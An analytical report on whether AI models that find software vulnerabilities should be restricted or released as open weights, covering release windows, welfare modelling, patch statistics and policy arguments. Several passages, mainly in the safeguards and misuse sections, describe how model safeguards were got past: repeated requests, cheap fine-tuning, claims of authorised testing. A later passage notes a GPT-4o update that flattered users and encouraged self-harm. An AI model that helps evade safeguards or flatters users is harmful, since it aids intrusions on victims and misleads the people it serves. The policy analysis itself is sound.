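| 0 (Landolt's assumption) | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.95 (Commey's illustration) | 58% | 70% | 72% |
| 3 (a four-month average wait) | 42% | 45% | 45% |

A longer window always helps if attackers cannot find substitutes. Otherwise, most of the benefit comes early. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 3 a year, a 168-day window achieves nearly as much as an endless one. In a more extreme case from Commey, defenders take an average of two years and attackers three months, and a full year of exclusive access succeeds only 11% of the time.

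Faster deployment helps more than a longer window. If defenders halved their average time to 73 days, the 168-day window would succeed 79% of the time, more often than an unlimited window would at the old speed. Commey also proves that the best window shrinks towards zero as attackers find substitutes faster, if a head start is the window's only benefit and every day of delay does some harm.

The release of Mythos Preview shows why the assumption matters. A 24-week window that opened with the April announcement would have closed on 22 September. More than three weeks before that, in late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could write browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. The attacker in Landolt's game would therefore have had a tool close to the defender's before the window closed, whatever Anthropic had done.

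Unlike the game, Commey's formula doesn't account for the fact that a patch also helps attackers. In the game, the attacker relied on working backwards from patches up to 21% of the time with one flaw and 54% with two, but stopped doing so when users patched all their machines within about two weeks. The formula also treats deployment as a single event. Mozilla may finish in April and a hospital's software supplier in November, so a window can succeed for one and fail for the other.

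### What early access to Mythos fixed

Firefox is the best published example of defenders making good use of a temporary lead. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla made the announcement on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic introduced the model (Ars Technica, *Mozilla*, 2026).

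The 271 bugs reflect the model's speed more than unusual skill. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects "finite" and thought that defenders could now find them all. If that is right, a temporary lead can do lasting good, because an attacker who gets a better model in September can't exploit a flaw that Mozilla fixed in April.

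The comparison with Opus 4.6 is rough, since the two searches may have differed in size. Mozilla was also unusually well placed, because it owns the code, employs people who know it and can send updates straight to users' browsers. Most software has no such owner, and much of it depends on libraries that volunteers maintain. Anthropic has also searched thousands of these open-source projects.

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the results for 22 May to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

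| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Still without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Over this period, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

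The two dates are 164 days apart, nearly the length of Landolt's window, so the figures allow a rough test of Commey's deployment rate. If all 629 patches were for flaws on the May list, 39% of that list had a patch after at least 164 days. A deployment rate of 2.5 a year would have fixed 67% in that time. The 39% figure corresponds to a rate of at most 1.1 a year, and at that rate a 168-day window succeeds about 33% of the time, not 58%.

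Anthropic may not know about every patch, and some of the reports may describe harmless bugs, so maintainers could be doing better than this. But a patch protects nobody until users install it, and the dashboard doesn't count installations.

In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice under a disclosure deadline, and Anthropic now publishes them once each deadline has passed. Outside security firms check the findings and notify maintainers, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Other programmes that send reports in bulk, several of which Lbath and colleagues compared, have similarly low patch rates, which makes the low share here less odd.

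| Programme | How reports reach the code's owner | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's own testing | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Project Zero | A small number of selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep | A small number of selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
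| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Syzbot is an automatic tester for the Linux kernel. Its figures come from 2019 to 2023, before language models were finding many real flaws, so maintainers were ignoring most bulk reports long before Mythos. The programmes differ in what they search and how serious their findings are, and many of Anthropic's reports are recent, so the reporting method can't explain the whole difference. But the gap between 25% and 5% within Anthropic's own programme suggests that checking reports first is worth the effort.

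In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for the same problem. It was set up to receive, verify and rank findings made with AI and pass them to the people who can act on them. Commey notes that the announcement did not include how many flaws the programme had helped to fix or how fast.

### More disclosures, but no faster fixes or attacks

Lbath and colleagues also looked for effects across all public software, using the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The list gained 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the four months to October. Among flaws whose age is known, serious ones at least ten years old turned up six to eleven times as often.

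Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the year's records name an AI system as the finder, though AI's real share is probably much larger. Records that vendors issue for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8, while those from outside parties such as bug-bounty programmes rose by a factor of 1.6. In earlier years, the outside parties' records had been growing faster. Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that code owners have gained most from AI so far, as supporters of a defender-first window would hope.

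Fixes have not become faster or slower overall. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a patch. In every year since 2016, the median fix has taken between 96 and 119 days. Vendors seem to finish shortly before the deadline, much as the deadline model predicts. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, which could be an early sign that vendors are struggling to keep up, but it is based on only 28 cases.

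Google's Chrome team is quicker. Its median time to fix a flaw reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days in 2026, down from 50 in the early 2020s. For reports that credit an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. All these medians count only fixed flaws, so they leave out the thousands of open-source flaws still waiting for a patch.

Attacks have not clearly sped up either. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. For those added soon after publication, the median delay between publication and listing has been two to five days every year since 2022, with data up to mid-July 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed on or before the day of publication, so defenders had no warning of these flaws.

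The security firm Mandiant uses a different measure, the average time from a patch to the first attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. For 2025 it estimated −7 days, meaning that on average attackers struck a week before the patch. Most of the fall happened before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI has added to a problem that was already serious.

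The steady figures may mean that attackers still make little use of these models or, as Lbath and colleagues also suggest, that defenders have handled far more findings without slowing down. Public records cannot show which explanation is right. A better test of a defender-first window would be to track the flaws that partners fixed during it and count how often attackers later tried to exploit them on unpatched machines.

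Many machines would still be unpatched when the window closed. In one study of businesses, a patch for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of computers. A 168-day window would close before then, even if the vendor had the patch ready on the first day. Lbath and colleagues also cite a Verizon report that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Automatic updates help considerably. In another study, silent updates reached half of vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

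Commey therefore recommends tying the end of a window to defenders' progress, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the patches. A developer would have to choose these milestones carefully. At the pace of the past summer, open-source maintainers would need almost four years to clear the flaws Anthropic has already reported, even if it reported no more, and a window that long would outlast any lead it was meant to protect. A shorter list of the most widely used and exposed software, with money for the repairs, would give defenders a target they could reach before attackers find a substitute.

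## Whether a preserved gap does more good than harm

Using restriction to preserve the gap probably makes a hospital safer if most of the people kept out are casual criminals, and less safe if most of them are the companies and volunteers who maintain its software. The gap could be the same size in both cases, so to choose between restriction and release, we need to estimate what each group would do with the capability.

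Commey does this with a welfare model, which adds up a policy's benefits and harms and gives later years less weight. Commey uses it to compare four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with almost no safeguards.

### What goes into the comparison

Commey counts five harms and benefits. Sophisticated adversaries do harm in proportion to their capability. Defenders protect in proportion to theirs, and protect more when many take part. Opportunistic misuse is a yearly harm that rises when access becomes cheap. Wider benefits include privacy, competition and control over one's own systems. Irreversible loss is the one-time harm of publishing something that nobody can withdraw.

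The table applies Commey's illustrative baseline to controlled access and to open weights with safeguards. It leaves out harm by sophisticated adversaries, which depends on how fast they find substitutes. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Per year | Controlled access | Safeguarded open weights | Change from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection by defenders | 0.699 | 1.305 | +0.606 |
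| Wider benefits | 0.080 | 0.340 | +0.260 |
| Opportunistic misuse | 0.025 | 0.236 | −0.211 |
| Irreversible loss | 0 | 0.133 | −0.133 |
| Total | | | +0.522 |

Under restriction, defenders provide 1.049 of protection when they have a substitute, but they have one for only two-thirds of the discounted time, which gives 0.699. Release gives them the model immediately and brings in many more defenders, so protection rises to 1.50. Commey then subtracts 13% because safeguards sometimes obstruct legitimate work. The irreversible loss of 0.38 occurs once, which is equivalent to 0.133 a year at a discount rate of 0.35.

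### The rate at which release overtakes restriction

Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries have the capability for a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted time, where λ is their substitution rate and ρ the discount rate. Release gives them the remaining fraction, ρ/(λ + ρ). If q is the model's usefulness to them and α (alpha) is the harm they do with each unit of capability, release adds

extra harm per year = α × q × ρ/(λ + ρ)

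This falls as λ rises, because fast adversaries would soon have had the capability anyway. Call the total of all the other changes G, which is 0.522 in the table. Release is better than restriction when G is larger than the extra harm. Setting the two equal and solving for λ gives the threshold:

λ* = ρ × (α·q/G − 1)

This is a rearrangement of Commey's Proposition 3. Restriction is better when adversaries find substitutes at a rate below λ*, and release is better above that rate. This threshold exists only if G lies between zero and α·q. If G is negative, release does net harm even when adversaries already have an equivalent model. If G is larger than α·q, release is better even if adversaries would never find one.

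With Commey's q of 1.10 for adversaries and equal weights on harm and protection, the threshold is 0.35 × (1.10/0.522 − 1), or about 0.39 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of about two years and seven months. This figure and the others in the next table are this report's own calculations from Commey's baseline, not results from the paper. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95, well above the threshold, so release is the better choice. Doubling opportunistic misuse raises the threshold to about 0.89, and release is then only slightly better.

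| Change to the baseline | Threshold, per year | Better policy if adversaries' rate is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | Release |
| Opportunistic misuse doubles | 0.89 | Release |
| Release brings no wider benefits | 1.12 | Restriction |
| Adversaries do twice as much harm | 1.13 | Restriction |
| Safeguards deter nobody | 2.45 | Restriction |
| Having many defenders at work adds nothing | 3.17 | Restriction |
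| Release adds no protection at all | None | Restriction, at any rate |

Much of the case for release depends on many separate maintainers and institutions finding and fixing things that a few selected partners would miss. If they don't, release is the better choice only if adversaries would find substitutes in under four months on average.

The measured lags in cybersecurity roughly indicate the real rate. If open models match closed ones after four to eight months and a capable adversary needs another month to put one to use, the adversary's rate is between 1.3 and 2.4 a year. That is above the first four thresholds and below the next two. But open models also help defenders. If defenders' rate were also 2.4, restriction would harm them less, and the baseline threshold would rise from 0.39 to 0.91.

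### Four policies at 2,048 points

Commey's full simulation compares all four policies and assumes that harm grows faster than the adversaries' lead, so one large gap does more damage than two gaps half its size. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years has the best welfare score, −1.067. Safeguarded open weights are next at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the simulation's two-year maximum.

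Since nobody knows the true inputs, Commey varied thirteen of them together and found the best policy at each of 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights won most often, at 43.6% of these combinations. The window came first at 31.3% of them and controlled access at 18.3%, which left only 6.8% for open weights with almost no safeguards.

These percentages depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Commey spread the points evenly across each range without evidence that a value at one end is as likely as a value at the other. Controlled access wins at 7.7% of points with narrower ranges and at 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%. Some of the wins are also very small. The window led by less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins.

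The simulation is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. The next table shows how often controlled access wins when one input is in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Wider benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Loss if a controlled system fails | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Adversaries' substitution rate | 25.3% | 12.9% |

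The amount of opportunistic misuse matters far more here than how soon adversaries will catch up, although arguments about restriction often concentrate on the latter. How quickly each side can use a published model also matters. When Commey added delays after release to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beat the window only if defenders got the model working before sophisticated adversaries did. A hospital that needs fourteen months to set up a model is far from meeting that condition.

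### When removable safeguards still help

Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, but removal takes some effort and a casual attacker may not bother. Commey assumes that safeguards do nothing against sophisticated adversaries and prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. They are worth including if

misuse prevented + irreversible loss avoided > protection lost + benefits lost

At the baseline, the left side is 0.433 a year and the right side is 0.255, so safeguards help even though they can be removed. They would still be worthwhile if they prevented only about a third of opportunistic misuse.

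Current safeguards may not stop even casual attackers from using open-weight models for hacking. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly ones that involved taking compiled programs apart, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already published thousands of text models retrained to disable safeguards, so a casual attacker doesn't need to know how to remove them.

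Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Open Technical Problems* describes studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. That is difficult in software security, because a model that can't recognise an attack is of little use to defenders.

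Chinese developers have nevertheless begun to weaken their models' hacking skills. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced these skills in its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest main Qwen model. China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The developers say they have also improved their models' defensive skills. If that works, the models would be less useful to attackers and more useful to defenders, which could do more good than any safeguard a user can switch off.

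### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for every copy of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems* uses these two models to explain why an error in an open release is harder to correct. The developer can stop distributing the weights, but that doesn't affect the copies already in use.

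AISI makes the same argument about misuse. Publishing a model's weights permanently gives up the host's control over users and safeguards, so AISI describes the risk from releasing a highly capable hacking model as persistent and irreversible. This is a good reason for a developer to wait when it is unsure what a model can do, because it can still release a restricted model later.

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a statement the company published on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever having sought a ban on open weights. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei argued that this would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals. His main worry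 was that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful models, whether or not it published them.

But Amodei thought that open weights could make cyberattacks and biological attacks more likely, and disputed that broad access must help defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence against it would take years even if everything went well. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and restrictions on chip sales to China.

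There is now some evidence that less skilled attackers can use AI agents successfully. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on attacks between May and August. CrowdStrike, a security firm, found that two of the four groups had little technical skill but still broke into several targets. It also observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in the first 29 days of October, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The increase may be partly due to CrowdStrike looking harder, but a near-tripling in a month is a reason to expect more misuse than earlier records showed.

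Software that helps models carry out attacks is also hard to take back once released. ARTEX is an open-source harness that lets a model plan and run an intrusion. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports. Both state-linked groups and extortion gangs have used ARTEX. One Chinese group, working mainly with a DeepSeek model, targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days and compromised about 140.

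These cases give only limited support for keeping weights closed. The four groups mostly used versions of Claude, a closed model, and got past its safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. DeepSeek sells hosted access to its models as well as publishing the weights, so an attacker who uses one may not have downloaded it. The Chinese group also didn't need a model as good as Mythos. Restricting the best model would have made little difference to these attackers, though withholding the next one may still keep them from getting a better model.

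### What restriction costs defenders

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that wide access should favour defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software, so they can check it before release. Saxe adds that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI, so defenders have more reason to adopt it than attackers do.

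Saxe's main proposal is to sell the best closed models widely, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. Attackers would be reluctant to rely on a service where a dedicated team is watching them. Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open models. Otherwise, much of the world's infrastructure may come to run on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. Saxe thinks this danger far outweighs the help that stronger open models would give attackers.

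Commey's simulation doesn't test Saxe's main proposal separately, because it puts all hosted access in one category and assumes that such access reaches few defenders. If defenders could sign up at once, and the service reached 60% as many of them as open weights would, open release would add only 0.025 of protection, rather than 0.606. Even if the service allowed as much opportunistic misuse as safeguarded open weights, open release would be the better choice only if adversaries' substitution rate exceeded 2.2. This assumes that sophisticated adversaries don't use the service themselves, and the attacks with Claude suggest that some would. But it shows that much of the case for open weights depends on hosted access being as narrow as Project Glasswing's.

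The number of defenders is also a weaker advantage than Saxe suggests. Thousands of maintainers could use a good model and still leave most of the flaws it finds unpatched, as Anthropic's reports to open-source projects have shown. Saxe wrote in July that no cyber crisis had followed from attackers' use of AI. The autumn attacks make that less reassuring, though they don't show that restriction would have prevented them.

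Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more concerned with countries that can't build their own models. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips AI needs, and China and the United States together have almost as many of these cloud regions as the rest of the world. For most other countries, a small open model is one of the few alternatives to sending their data to a foreign company. Restricting such models would make these countries more dependent and push some users towards smuggled chips, unapproved tools and unsupervised suppliers.

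Gomes's evidence for this last effect is mixed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, so some buyers evade controls. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But those employees were breaking their employers' rules, which is weak evidence of what a country would do without open weights. Neither figure shows that evasion cancels out the effect of a restriction.

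Gomes accepts that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but notes that hosted models have a similar weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model for less than $0.20, using ten training examples and the company's own retraining service. Gomes therefore proposes putting the controls in the chips. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and check in periodically with an authority, and their performance would drop if they didn't. The plan would leave older chips uncontrolled for years and would need a very few manufacturers to cooperate. It would also reduce the privacy that makes people want to run models themselves.

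### Power in a few companies

If only a few companies have the most capable models, everyone else has to accept their prices, rules and judgement about who deserves access. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this "digital feudalism", because businesses and public agencies would have to rent tools they can't inspect or change. It argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict a general-purpose technology, but concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model after discovering a danger.

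The industry made a similar argument in July 2026, in an open letter that Microsoft organised. The letter warns that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure (Microsoft, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The 19 days when Anthropic's customers had no access to Fable 5 are a mild example of such a failure. A theft, a political order or a technical fault at one provider could do much more damage.

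Commey's baseline assigns no loss to concentrated power under controlled access. If controlled access carried the same expected loss as open release, 0.38, the two would cancel out and the threshold would fall from 0.39 to 0.24. The harm from concentrated power is even harder to estimate than the harm from a leaked model, but setting it to zero favours restriction.

Both sides have commercial interests. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Many of the letter's signatories would also profit from open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Open weights also leave much of the current balance of power unchanged, since the United States has about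 three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Commey's substitution rates represent. It also depends on whether people can apply the knowledge, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to deploy that defence everywhere it is needed.

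Software flaws do well on these tests because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update can deliver it. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Some viruses are worse still, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine against them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

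Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their warning when AI's best-known dangers were fake text and imitated voices, which exploit people's trust and can't be patched. The case for release is stronger for models that find software flaws, although slow patching makes it weaker than the theory suggests. Biology fits the warning much better. If release gives defenders no extra protection, G in Commey's model falls to −0.084, and restriction is better even if sophisticated adversaries already have the capability. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws and withhold one that is good at designing viruses.

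According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply it but could not have made the discovery themselves. They call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". A model that can do the work unaided extends the zone to less skilled actors, both casual criminals and small hospitals.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Their argument is a problem for any calculation that takes the adversaries' substitution rate as given, because that rate depends partly on other developers' releases. Like a series of marginal-risk assessments, such a calculation can make each release look harmless even when the releases are harmful together.

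But a rule for the whole field would also delay defenders. Suppose other developers' releases contribute 0.60 to each side's rate, so that a general restriction would leave adversaries with 0.35 and defenders with 0.10. With Commey's baseline values, open release would then add 0.25 more harm by adversaries and 0.47 more protection than when only one developer was deciding, so the comparison would favour release by a larger margin. For a capability that defenders can't use, the same comparison would favour restriction.

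Events this autumn have tested an earlier claim by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and more than a month after Z.ai published its weights there was little public sign of damage. Disclosures of critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software then came so quickly that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and admits that "fine" understates the turbulence for anyone who wasn't expecting it.

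Whatever the October disclosures show, Lambert's comparison has a weakness, because GLM-5.3 came out in late August, after defenders had been using Mythos for more than four months. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox by then, and Z.ai had warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. A fairly quiet September therefore doesn't show that an open release in April would have been equally quiet. The disclosures don't prove Lambert wrong, though, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and many of the disclosures came from people trying to fix the software.

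The two sides are closer on testing than on release. Amodei wants mandatory testing, and AI Frontiers would accept outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. But tests of what a model does can't measure how soon adversaries would find a substitute or whether defenders would install the patches. Commey points out that two equally capable models may therefore deserve different release policies.
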